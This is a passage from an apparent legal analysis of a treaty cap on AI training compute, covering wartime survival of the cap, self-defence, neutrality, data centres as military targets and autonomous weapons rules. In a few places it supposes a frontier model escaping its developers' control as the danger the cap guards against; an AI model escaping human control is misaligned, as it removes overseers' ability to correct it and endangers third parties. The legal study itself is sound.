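If a tribunal applied the passage to the victim in scenario B, where the attacker never joined the agreement, the result would depend on the reading it chose. Under the first reading, the victim could exceed the cap as soon as it was lawfully defending itself. Under the second, it would have to take into account the danger that a larger model poses to every other state and explain why a smaller training run would not be enough. The second reading is close to the strict reading of Article 14 of the ILC articles.

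### The survival of the state

In its best-known finding, in paragraph 105, the Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law. It added that it could not decide whether such use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when the state's survival is at stake.

The fourteen judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried the finding with his casting vote. The judges voted on the paragraph's two sentences together, so the tally does not show what each judge thought of the second. Three of the seven opponents had also voted against the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons exists, and presumably found the paragraph too permissive. The American, French and British judges also voted against the paragraph, but they had accepted that no such ban exists.

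This passage would be a poor authority for breaking the compute cap in a desperate war, though a government that wanted to do so would certainly cite it. The judges said only that they could not decide whether using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would be lawful, and *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* denies that this meant "leaving the door ajar" to legality. The passage also concerns the use of a weapon, not when a state may stop performing a treaty. Few wars threaten a state's survival, and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan might not threaten the survival of either country.

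Two less famous statements in the opinion are more useful to a state defending the cap. The Court held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons should also comply with the treaties that "expressly deal with" them, and it did not apply to those treaties the test it used for environmental ones. In paragraph 39 it observed that a weapon already unlawful under a treaty does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose under the UN Charter, such as self-defence. An agreement that expressly limits large training runs looks much more like a nuclear weapons treaty than an environmental one.

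This argument is also limited because both statements are about using weapons, while the cap restricts making something that may or may not become one. The Court distinguished making weapons from using them. It noted that a series of treaties restricted the acquisition, manufacture, possession, deployment and testing of nuclear weapons, and concluded that these treaties foreshadowed a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

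### What would prove an intention of total restraint?

A treaty can survive the outbreak of war and still not bind a state acting in self-defence. An adviser who has shown that the cap is still in force must therefore also show that the parties meant it as an obligation of "total restraint", one that holds even against a claim of self-defence. The 1996 opinion did not list the evidence that would show this, but the ordinary rules of interpretation suggest where to look.

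| Evidence | Points to total restraint | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The words "including armed conflict", or a cap that names defence ministries | A defence exemption or a right to suspend in war |
| Purpose | A preamble that names wartime loss of control as a danger | A preamble concerned only with commercial AI |
| Negotiating record | Delegates proposed an exception for war and the others rejected it | Delegates assumed openly that war would release them |
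| Declarations on joining | None, or prompt objections to any | Self-defence declarations that no party opposed |

The model agreement has some of the textual evidence. Its cap binds the state itself as well as the companies under its jurisdiction, and it has no exemption for the armed forces. Environmental treaties have often included such exemptions. The marine pollution rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea do not apply to warships. A 1954 convention on oil pollution at sea let any government that considered itself affected by a war, even as a neutral, suspend all or part of the convention. Because governments have written such provisions before, a tribunal could treat their absence from an AI agreement as evidence of what the parties intended.

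In 1996 the judges accepted that nuclear war could be a catastrophe for the environment and that the environment includes the health of "generations unborn", but they still did not read environmental treaties as requiring total restraint in war. An argument that the cap survives armed conflict because of its purpose therefore has to show more than that the cap protects outsiders and future people.

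A better argument is that a wartime exception would defeat the cap, though it would not defeat most environmental treaties. A treaty on river pollution still does some good elsewhere if a state at war pollutes a river, but if that state trains a model that escapes its control, every other party's compliance may have achieved nothing. Both sides in a war also usually claim self-defence, so an exception for states making that claim would suspend the cap in nearly every serious conflict.

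The Court's reason for finding that environmental treaties do not impose total restraint in wartime also applies poorly to the cap. It is hard to believe that governments meant to limit their right of self-defence when they signed treaties about pollution or endangered species. But a government that agrees to limit a technology with obvious military uses knows it is giving up a possible means of defence. States can validly do this. The opinion quotes the Court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, according to which the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

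The opposing government would answer that it gave up larger models as part of a bargain in which inspectors would confirm that its rivals had done the same. It would say that nobody intended to keep to that bargain alone while losing a war. It would also cite the "supreme interests" clause, but that clause's notice period would be pointless if a state could ignore the cap on the day of an attack.

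Declarations that states make when joining a treaty could decide whether its limits hold in wartime. In 1967 Latin American states created a nuclear-weapon-free zone through the Treaty of Tlatelolco. In a protocol to the treaty, the five nuclear powers promised never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its parties. Britain and the United States declared that they could reconsider if a party committed aggression with the help of a nuclear power. France declared that the promise did not affect its right of self-defence, and the Soviet Union reserved a right to review its position. China attached no such condition. None of the treaty's parties objected to these declarations, and the Court relied on that when it concluded that the nuclear powers had kept a right to use the weapons in some circumstances.

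The same thing could happen to a compute cap within weeks of its signature. If the United States or China declared on joining that nothing in the agreement affected its right of self-defence, the other parties would have to object promptly or their silence would be used against them. Under the model agreement's present text, with no declarations either way, the case for total restraint is reasonable but unproven. A tribunal that followed the 1996 approach would start from the right of self-defence and look for clear evidence that the parties had limited it. It would almost certainly not find that evidence for the register and the inspections, which could reveal targets.

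### The presumption and the weather-weapon treaty

The International Law Commission's articles presume that environmental treaties continue in war, but the 1996 opinion supports this only indirectly, and state practice supports it even less. The Commission cited no case in which a state at war had complied with an environmental treaty because it felt bound to, and it observed that these treaties vary enormously in subject.

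The convention on environmental modification certainly applies in war, because it forbids the hostile use of environmental modification techniques. The United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam between 1967 and 1972 to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. After this became public, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the convention in 1975, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text the following year.

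The parties to the Environmental Modification Convention promise not to harm one another using environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. Any one of these effects is enough, whereas Additional Protocol I requires all three. The convention has unlimited duration and no withdrawal clause. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it.

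So the three powers have accepted a restraint that applies in war, protects the environment and has no withdrawal clause. But they gave up very little, because the effect of cloud seeding on the rain was uncertain and nobody had shown that it could decide a battle. They also kept the right to research and develop the techniques, and to use them for peaceful purposes. A compute cap does the opposite, because it restricts development but not use. The convention also protects only its parties, so they never promised to spare an enemy outside it, which is the problem in scenario B.

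### The 27 principles of 2022

The Commission returned to the subject in 2013 and finished its work nine years later. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* (2022) sets out 27 principles covering the periods before, during and after a war. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote but only took note of the principles, so they are not a treaty. According to the preamble, they are recommendations except where they reflect duties that states already have under treaties or custom.

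The verb gives a first indication of which is which. Nine of the principles use only "should", including those on creating protected zones, holding companies accountable for harm in war zones and repairing damage when no one can be made to pay. Most of the others use "shall" or state a prohibition, such as the unqualified ban on pillaging natural resources.

The word "shall" in the International Law Commission's draft principles is not a reliable sign that a rule is customary law. Principle 3 says states "shall" take effective measures to protect the environment "pursuant to their obligations under international law". The Commission explains in its commentary that this phrase means the principle adds nothing to states' existing duties. Similar phrases introduce the ban on methods of war that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage, and the ban on hostile environmental modification.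 In the Lieber Institute's *The ILC Draft Principles on Protection of the Environment in Armed Conflict* (2022), Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, who assisted the Commission's rapporteur that year, argues that such wording let the Commission reproduce treaty rules without settling whether they are also custom. He adds that the rule against attacking the environment in reprisal has no such phrase, although its status is just as contested.

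None of the 27 principles states that environmental treaties continue in war, though some governments had wanted this. CEOBS's *2019's UN General Assembly debate on the protection of the environment* reported that Austria called for confirmation that international environmental law "continues to apply during armed conflicts". Principle 13 is weaker. It requires states to respect the environment in accordance with applicable international law and "in particular" the law of armed conflict, which implies that other law may also apply. The commentary on principle 3 confirms that a state's duties before, during and after a war can come from environmental and human rights law. But each state's duties still depend on the law that binds it, so a lawyer has to show separately that a given treaty is in force.

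The principles give some support to the second reading of the 1996 opinion. An earlier draft required states to consider the environment when applying the rules on proportionality and military necessity. Pantazopoulos reports that the Commission dropped this as redundant and put a similar sentence in the preamble. In its commentary, the Commission traces that sentence to the opinion and gives assessing necessity and proportionality as an example of when environmental factors count.

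Principle 21 comes closest to the concern behind the cap. It requires an occupying power to take appropriate measures to keep activities in the occupied territory from causing significant harm to the environment of other states. No equivalent rule exists for AI. If one did, an army that captured a region with large data centres and ran them itself would be answerable to states outside the war.

### Compensation for the Gulf War oil damage

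Under principle 9, a state whose unlawful act damages the environment in connection with a war must make full reparation, including for damage to the environment itself. Iraq is the main example of a state that has paid.

As Iraqi forces retreated from Kuwait in early 1991, they set fire to more than 600 oil wells. They also released millions of barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. Firefighters put out the last fire in November. In April the Security Council declared Iraq liable for all direct losses from its invasion, including environmental damage. It then created a commission to pay compensation from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first up to 30%.

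Governments claimed about $85 billion for environmental damage and the cost of dealing with it. The commission awarded about $5.3 billion, or 6%, because claimants had to show that the damage was real, that it resulted directly from the invasion and that the proposed repairs were reasonable. Some of the money went to Iran and Jordan, which had not fought in the war. The commission awarded $52.4 billion across all types of claims, and Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, almost 31 years after the war.

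Iraq owed the money because its invasion was unlawful under the UN Charter, so the case is weaker evidence about treaties than it seems. Iraq had not joined Additional Protocol I or ratified the convention on environmental modification. It was party to a 1978 regional convention against pollution of the Gulf, but the Council's decision meant that no one had to determine whether that convention had survived the war.

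A breach of the compute cap would be much harder to compensate. Iraq had lost the war, it had oil to sell, and no permanent member of the Security Council protected it. The United States or China could veto a similar scheme. The harm may also be impossible to price, since a model above the cap might do no visible damage for years, or it may be too large for any state to pay for. A winning state that paid in full would still have the model.

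### An environmental treaty or an arms limit?

Environmental treaties and a compute cap both protect people who have no part in the war, including people not yet born, from harm that crosses borders. This is a good reason to presume that both survive the outbreak of fighting.

The resemblance is weaker on military stakes, which matter most to a defence ministry, because environmental treaties seldom limit anything that could decide a war. A belligerent may have to move an airfield to obey a treaty on protected wetlands, and it loses almost nothing by obeying the ban on weather weapons. Obeying the cap may mean that a belligerent gives up the best hacking tool it could have built. States' tolerance of environmental duties in wartime is therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate the cap.

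The comparison also has a legal drawback. If a tribunal treats the cap as an environmental treaty, the cap is presumed to survive, but the Court's finding that such treaties do not require total restraint also applies. Treating it as an arms limit would strengthen the argument for total restraint but remove the presumption of survival, because the Commission left arms control off its list.

An adviser defending the cap could try to argue both that it survives because of the danger to outsiders and that it does not yield to self-defence because of its military character. Nothing in the opinion rules this out, since whether a treaty survives the outbreak of war and whether it restrains self-defence are separate questions. The other side would object that a limit with that much military importance is the kind of political treaty that war has traditionally ended.

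## Applying humanitarian law alongside the AI agreement

Even if a compute cap survived both the outbreak of war and a claim of self-defence, a defence ministry could still argue that humanitarian law, as the law made for war, replaces peacetime rules on military technology. On that argument, a ministry that broke the cap to train a new model would have done nothing wrong as long as it used the model in line with humanitarian law.

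This argument fails mainly because the two bodies of law cover different acts. Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, contrasts arms control treaties, which restrict the development, production and possession of weapons, with the laws of armed conflict, which restrict only their use. A state that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and used it only to schedule ambulances would breach the cap but not humanitarian law. An army that bombed a hospital with the help of a small, permitted model would breach humanitarian law but not the cap. Humanitarian law therefore cannot replace the cap, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of the cap.

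### Displacing a rule or interpreting it

The ministry would call humanitarian law the *lex specialis*, the more specific law. In its 2011 commentary, the International Law Commission uses that term only for the law "governing the conduct of hostilities". A training run in a state's own data centre is not part of the hostilities, even if the army wants the result.

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice used humanitarian law to interpret a human rights treaty. Judges have since used it mainly to interpret other treaties rather than displace them.

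The *Wall* opinion of 2004 concerned the barrier that Israel was building, largely inside the occupied West Bank. Israel argued that human rights treaties were meant for peacetime. The Court answered that they continue to apply in armed conflict unless a state has derogated from them under a clause that allows it. It said that some rights fall only under humanitarian law, some only under human rights law, and some under both. It called humanitarian law the *lex specialis*, but found that Israel had breached treaties of both kinds. In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court repeated this three-way division without the term *lex specialis*, and held Uganda responsible under both bodies of law for abuses by its troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cap is analogous to the rights that fall outside humanitarian law, since only the AI agreement deals with training runs.

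The ministry's best authority is *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. British troops captured Tarek Hassan in Iraq in April 2003 and held him for several days. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted grounds for detention, which do not include holding prisoners of war or civilians who threaten security. Britain had not derogated from the article. The court nevertheless found no breach, by thirteen votes to four, because it read the list in light of the Geneva Conventions, which allow such detention. It held that Article 5 still applied alongside humanitarian law, so the detention could not be arbitrary. The dissenters thought the majority had added an exception that the text ruled out.

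*Hassan* shows that judges may read an unwritten wartime exception into a precise text, so a figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP may not keep them from doing the same with the AI agreement. But the Geneva Conventions expressly provide for detaining prisoners of war, while no rule of humanitarian law authorises a large training run. The majority also relied on states' consistent practice of detaining people in international conflicts without derogating, and there is no similar practice for AI.

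The Commission's 2006 study on the fragmentation of international law, led by Martti Koskenniemi, supports this distinction. According to the study, a specific rule takes priority over a general one only if both deal with the same subject, and lawyers should first look for a reading that lets a state comply with both. A belligerent can easily comply with both the cap and humanitarian law, although it may fight less effectively. The study also recommends caution in giving priority to a specific rule where this would harm third parties, whom the cap is partly meant to protect.

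Humanitarian law could still help interpret the agreement, which forbids a party to let anyone under its jurisdiction exceed the limit. If one party occupied a region with large data centres, the law of occupation would make it responsible for public order there. That is a good reason to treat the data centres as under its jurisdiction. The limit would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the occupier, rather than the occupied state, would be responsible for enforcing it there.

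### Reviewing a model as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I connects the two bodies of law. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other international law that binds it. Dienelt counts arms control treaties among the rules that reviewers must check. The duty also applies in peacetime.

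Reviewers could find that a model trained in breach of the compute cap is lawful to use, unless the agreement also banned the use of such models. Although the cap would therefore seem to be part of the review, it bans only training, and reviewers consider a weapon's use.

Whether Article 36 covers a general-purpose model depends on how an army uses it. States have no agreed definition of a weapon, as Dienelt notes. A 2005 Australian instruction includes targeting devices in its definition, while American rules cover devices designed to kill, injure, disable or destroy. A model that drafts letters for a supply office fits neither definition. If engineers connect the same model to an armed drone so that it selects targets, the army should review the combined system. Software that only recommends targets to staff, as Maven did in the Iran war, is harder to classify. It would probably need a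 review under the Australian wording, and other states might call it a "means or method of warfare", a term that is also vague.

Even read broadly, Article 36 would apply too late to support the cap. The article binds states, so a company training a model for the public has no duty to review it. The duty begins when a state considers the model for warfare, and by then the training run that exceeded the cap may be over.

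The review is also weak in practice. Article 36 sets no standard for it and does not say what must happen if a weapon fails. Dienelt names only nine states that have acknowledged having a procedure, including the United States, which never joined the Protocol. During the negotiations in the 1970s, some delegations wanted a committee of 31 states that would recommend bans on particular weapons. Opponents objected that such proposals implied disarmament, which was outside the conference's task. The delegates instead recommended a separate conference, which led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. So governments deliberately kept limits on particular weapons separate from the general law of war.

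### Data centres as military objectives

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a deliberate military attack on commercial data centres. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

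NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reported that American or Israeli forces had hit a data centre in Tehran in March. Iran claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, but local authorities denied it, according to IT Brief New Zealand. On 3 April a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

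Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker may target only military objectives. An object counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

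The usual tests for a data centre are how an army uses it now ("use") and how it plans to use it ("purpose"). According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, a site that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would meet the first test, but one that only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers would not. A contract between the owner and the armed forces is not enough, because the particular site must serve them. American ownership is not enough either, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out in response to Iranian threats against American companies. When in doubt, the attacker must presume the site is civilian.

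The data centre in Tehran shows how differently the first test can be read. It belonged to Bank Sepah, which reportedly pays Iranian soldiers' salaries, according to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon's law of war manual says an object's contribution need not be direct or proximate, but an International Law Association study requires a proximate connection to the fighting, which a payroll system would probably lack.

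The case against the strikes on Amazon's data centres is stronger. There is no public evidence that any military was using the sites, and American rules generally keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews, in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Iranian state television said the aim was to identify what role the centres played in supporting the enemy. That aim would not justify the strikes, because an attacker has to establish a target's role before striking it.

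A cluster that trains frontier models is a military objective only if it is in military use or due to be. *Just Security* argues that a data centre does not qualify merely because a model now used in the war was once trained there. A cluster training a model that a defence ministry has ordered for the current war probably does qualify. But if a company is training its next commercial model, an attacker who thinks the army might buy it is only speculating.

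Once an army uses part of a data centre, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still cancel the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible building as part of that harm, but the ICRC does. On the ICRC's view, the attacker would have to weigh the loss of any servers it could identify as purely civilian, and consider a cyber operation or a narrower strike instead. Both sides count foreseeable deaths and injuries further away, such as those caused by the failure of a hospital's systems, but not inconvenience, such as a day without online banking.

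The scarcity of AI chips increases the military advantage of destroying them. Destroying the chips that run or train an army's models may seriously disrupt its operations because they are hard to replace, whereas destroying one copy of its data achieves little if other sites hold copies. A larger military advantage can justify more civilian harm. The sites that the model agreement covers would therefore be among the most valuable targets.

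Governments also have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians. These can include keeping military work out of civilian data centres. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modular ones for the Pentagon. Israel argues that commercial clouds offer computing power it could not get otherwise. The agreement's register would do little to show which sites are civilian, because it records how many chips a site has, not whose work runs on them.

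### Inspectors and their equipment

Inspectors from the monitoring body would have the ordinary protection of civilians, but not the special status of medical staff. A belligerent may not target them. It may strike a military objective while they are inside, but only if it has taken feasible precautions and does not expect excessive civilian harm. It must also give a warning where circumstances permit. The host government may not keep inspectors at a site to deter an attack, because that would be using them as human shields.

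Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR raises, but does not settle, the question of whether this applies to technicians at data centres that an army uses. Inspectors who count chips and check serial numbers for an international body would not be taking a direct part, but they would be if they sent one belligerent the coordinates of the other's military cluster for an air strike, and the host would probably treat that as spying as well. Inspectors would be safer if they reported only to the monitoring body.

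The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, covers inspectors who are enemy nationals. They may normally leave the host country, which may intern them only if its security absolutely requires it. Inspectors from a neutral state do not have the Convention's full protection while their government has normal diplomatic relations with the host, because the drafters expected their embassy to look after them.

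Cameras, seals and sensors are normally civilian objects, so an attacker may not aim at them. But if they are in a building that has become a military objective, the attacker might not have to count damage to them as civilian harm under the American and Israeli view. Humanitarian law also does not stop the host from switching off a camera, since this is not an attack, so only the AI agreement forbids it.

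### Attacking a data centre that breaks the cap

A breach of the cap does not by itself justify an attack. Under the UN Charter, training a model above the cap is not an armed attack, and countermeasures against a treaty breach may not involve force. If the two states are already at war, whether the data centre is a military objective depends on the two tests in Article 52, not on the treaty breach.

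| What the data centre is doing | Breach of the cap? | Military objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 10²⁵ FLOP model for drug research | Yes | No |
| Training a 10²⁵ FLOP model to break into enemy networks during the war | Yes | Probably |
| Running a small model that selects targets for an army | No | Yes |
| Running banking services | No | No |

Inspectors' findings could still matter as evidence. A secret training run on a military base suggests a planned military use, but a state that attacked the base would have to justify the strike by that use, not by the size of the run. It also could not justify the strike as a reprisal for breaking the AI agreement, because belligerent reprisals respond to violations of humanitarian law.

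A civilian laboratory close to building an AI system that could escape remains a civilian object, because the danger it poses may be enormous but is not a contribution to military action. The Protective Actions clause in the MIRI draft could not change this. A cyber operation that erased the unfinished model without damaging any machines might avoid the ban on attacking civilian objects, since lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. The operation would still need a justification under the law on resorting to force or the law of countermeasures.

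### Autonomous weapons

States are also discussing new rules on how armies use AI. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states in support.

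The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

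The change could bring general-purpose AI models within the definition. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and software, the parts that find and confirm a target may change from one attack to the next. A component might therefore count as part of the weapon just because it is capable of contributing, and states might have to review it under Article 36. On that reading, a commercial model in a distant data centre could be part of a weapon system, although Sari thinks it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

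On 21 November 2026, the Convention's 128 parties agreed in Geneva to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some governments objected to the word "negotiate". Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expected the work to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

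Rules on autonomous weapons would not replace a compute cap, because a ministry could follow them and still train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP to break into computer networks. A drone can find and attack people using a model trained with far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would not prevent autonomous weapons. If an army connected a frontier model to its missiles, both sets of rules would apply, the cap to the model's training and the weapons rules to the resulting weapon.

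Rules on using autonomous weapons would have a much stronger claim to survive the outbreak of war than the cap, because the law of armed conflict is one of the categories in the annex to the ILC articles. But a belligerent could also use those rules against the cap, by arguing that states had chosen to regulate military AI in wartime only through limits on use, and that the new instrument was the *lex specialis*. The 2006 fragmentation study offers a good answer, since it applies that principle to rules on the same subject, and limits on use and limits on training deal with different subjects. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by stating in the new instrument that it does not affect stricter limits on developing AI in other treaties.

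## Supplying chips, computing power and AI services to states at war

Humanitarian law mainly binds the states that are fighting. Neutrality law determines how far a party that stays out of a war may go in supplying one of the states fighting it, as in scenario C.

The main written rules on neutrality date from 1907, but the International Court of Justice treated neutrality as current law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges held that neutrality applies in every international armed conflict, "whatever type of weapons might be used" (paragraph 89, quoted in the International Law Commission's 2011 commentary). An army's use of AI therefore does not take a war outside neutrality law. But the judges endorsed the principle "whatever its content" and made it subject to the UN Charter, without saying what a neutral state may sell or whether it may help the victim of an attack.

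### The rules of 1907

The most relevant rules are in two conventions signed at The Hague in 1907: the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, which covers war on land, and the *Convention concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War*.

- A neutral state may not supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever".
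- It need not stop private exports of arms or of anything else useful to an army or fleet.
- It need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph cables, telephone cables or radio equipment, whether the state or a company owns them.
- If it restricts private exports or communications, it must apply the restriction impartially to both sides.

Only the naval convention contains the ban on state supply, but lawyers apply the ban to war on land too. Each convention applies only if all the belligerents have joined it, and Britain never ratified either. These limits matter less because most writers regard the rules as customary law, according to Tang's *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (2026).

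Equal treatment does not excuse state supply. A government that sold shells to both armies would breach the ban twice.

### Four ways to supply an army

Suppose a belligerent's army wants computing power, chips or a new model from a neutral country.

| Supply | Does the neutral state breach its duties? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A state-owned data centre runs the army's AI | Probably | The work is civilian, or the site only carries data |
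| A private cloud company runs it | Usually not | The government pays, or the army has its own closed site there |
| A company exports chips under licence | Usually not | Officials favour one side |
| A company trains a model for the army | Unclear | The army directs attacks from the neutral country |

When a state owns the data centre, the government is plainly the supplier, so the question is whether computing power counts as war material. Tang would judge an item by its effect on the war instead of its type, a test that would cover AI tools that select targets for drones or analyse battlefield data. Switzerland's War Material Act is narrower. It covers equipment that is designed or modified for combat and that civilians do not generally use, so it does not cover ordinary AI chips.

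Tang supports the broad view with a French list of contraband from the Second World War, which included maps, tools and machinery. This is weak support, because contraband lists cover goods that a belligerent may seize from private traders, not goods that neutral governments are forbidden to supply. Still, a government that ran a targeting model for a foreign army would struggle to deny that it had supplied something of military value. Renting the same machines to the belligerent's hospitals would carry less legal risk.

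The government might also rely on the rule about cables, which covers state-owned equipment. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, France holds that sending a belligerent's data through a neutral country's networks does not violate neutrality if it has no effects there. But a data centre that produces a list of targets does much more than carry messages.

If a private company provides the same service, the neutral state normally doesn't have to stop it. Militaries already use foreign servers. According to Just Security, Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in October 2025. Neutrality law covers only wars between states, so it may not have applied to the fighting in Gaza, but an army could use foreign servers in the same way against another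 state. Under their 2021 cloud contract with Israel, Google and Amazon instead built server farms in Israel, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). That hardware is therefore not on neutral territory.

A neutral state's freedom to leave companies alone has limits. A belligerent may not set up a radio station in a neutral country to communicate with its forces, or use one that it built there before the war for purely military purposes and that was not open for public messages. The neutral government must prevent both. By analogy, it should probably close a data centre that a foreign army built there for its own use, but could let a commercial cloud open to any customer keep operating.

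The land convention also requires a neutral government to make sure companies owning cables or radio equipment treat both sides impartially. If this duty extends to cloud companies, a government could have trouble meeting it when a company cuts off one army for political reasons but keeps serving its enemy.

The best precedent for a model trained in a neutral country is the *Alabama*, a warship that a shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The ship left England unarmed in July 1862, took on guns in the Azores and captured more than 60 Union vessels. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships. Article 8 of the naval convention requires a neutral government to use the means at its disposal to prevent anyone from arming or fitting out a ship that it has reason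 to believe will fight a state with which it is at peace.

A general-purpose model that an army later adapts to select targets resembles the *Alabama* when it left port. But the duty covers only ships, and private dealers may export other weapons freely. A company that sends the finished model abroad as a file is probably just exporting it. The analogy is stronger if the model stays in a data centre in the neutral country and directs attacks from there, because the army is then using neutral territory as a base. Using the data centre this way would also give the enemy a reason to strike it, and UNIDIR warns that such strikes could spread a war well beyond the main fighting.

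The compute cap binds a neutral party whoever the customer is, so there is no need to ask whether neutrality law allows training runs above the cap. Neutrality law still matters for smaller runs and for running existing models.

### Licences and government shareholdings

In 1907 private arms dealers could often export without a permit. Today governments license most arms exports, and several also license exports of advanced chips. A belligerent can therefore argue that a state indirectly supplied the enemy by approving a private sale.

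Tang reads "indirectly" broadly, so that a state may supply goods indirectly just by approving a private sale. But Tang accepts that licensing alone does not show partiality, since governments often require licences to meet other legal duties. If every licence counted as state supply, the freedom to leave private exports alone would not cover regulated goods, but a government could arm one side by choosing which sales to approve if none did.

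A workable test is how the government is involved in the sale. The sale remains private if the government applies general criteria that it had before the war and treats both sides alike. If it lends the buyer money, orders a manufacturer to give an army priority or waives its usual rules for that army, the government is taking part in the supply.

Switzerland takes a stricter approach than the 1907 rules, which would have allowed private sales to continue on equal terms. Three weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) announced that the government could not authorise exports of war materiel to the countries involved while the conflict lasted. Existing licences stayed valid because the government saw no direct link between them and the war, according to Le News' *Switzerland halts new arms exports to America* (2026). A group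 of officials would keep reviewing those licences, along with exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are one example of such goods.

Government shareholdings raise a similar problem. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and in August 2025 the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company exercises governmental powers or acts under the state's instructions, direction or control. Share ownership alone is not enough. TSMC's sales would therefore not meet this test if the government were only a passive investor, but they probably would if it told the company to fill an ally's military order first.

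The ban on indirect supply may also cover help that does not meet the test for attributing a company's conduct to a state. Tang reports that Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on grounds of neutrality when the European Union voted to finance lethal aid for Ukraine. Those governments evidently thought that paying for another state's weapons deliveries could breach their duties. By that reasoning, a neutral state that subsidised computing time for a belligerent's army would have a weak legal case even if a private company owned the servers.

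### Foreign cloud and satellite services in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most extensive recent evidence of how states treat digital help in wartime. Microsoft has warned the Ukrainian government about Russian cyberattacks, and Amazon helped it move essential data to the cloud, where Russian missiles could not easily destroy it. Ukrainian forces have also used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate. The US Agency for International Development bought more than 1,300 of the first 5,000 terminals it delivered with SpaceX in 2022. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it was paying for Starlink services for Ukraine.

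Tang thinks the United States probably breached neutrality by endorsing and coordinating Microsoft's work. A senior Pentagon official had said that the company's information sharing had a direct impact on the course of the war. Tang adds that the breach was probably justified as a countermeasure against Russia's aggression. The official's praise is weak evidence of a breach, since praising a company after the event does not supply anything. Any coordination beforehand would matter more. The Starlink contract is a clearer example of state supply, because the American government itself paid for a service that helped an army fight.

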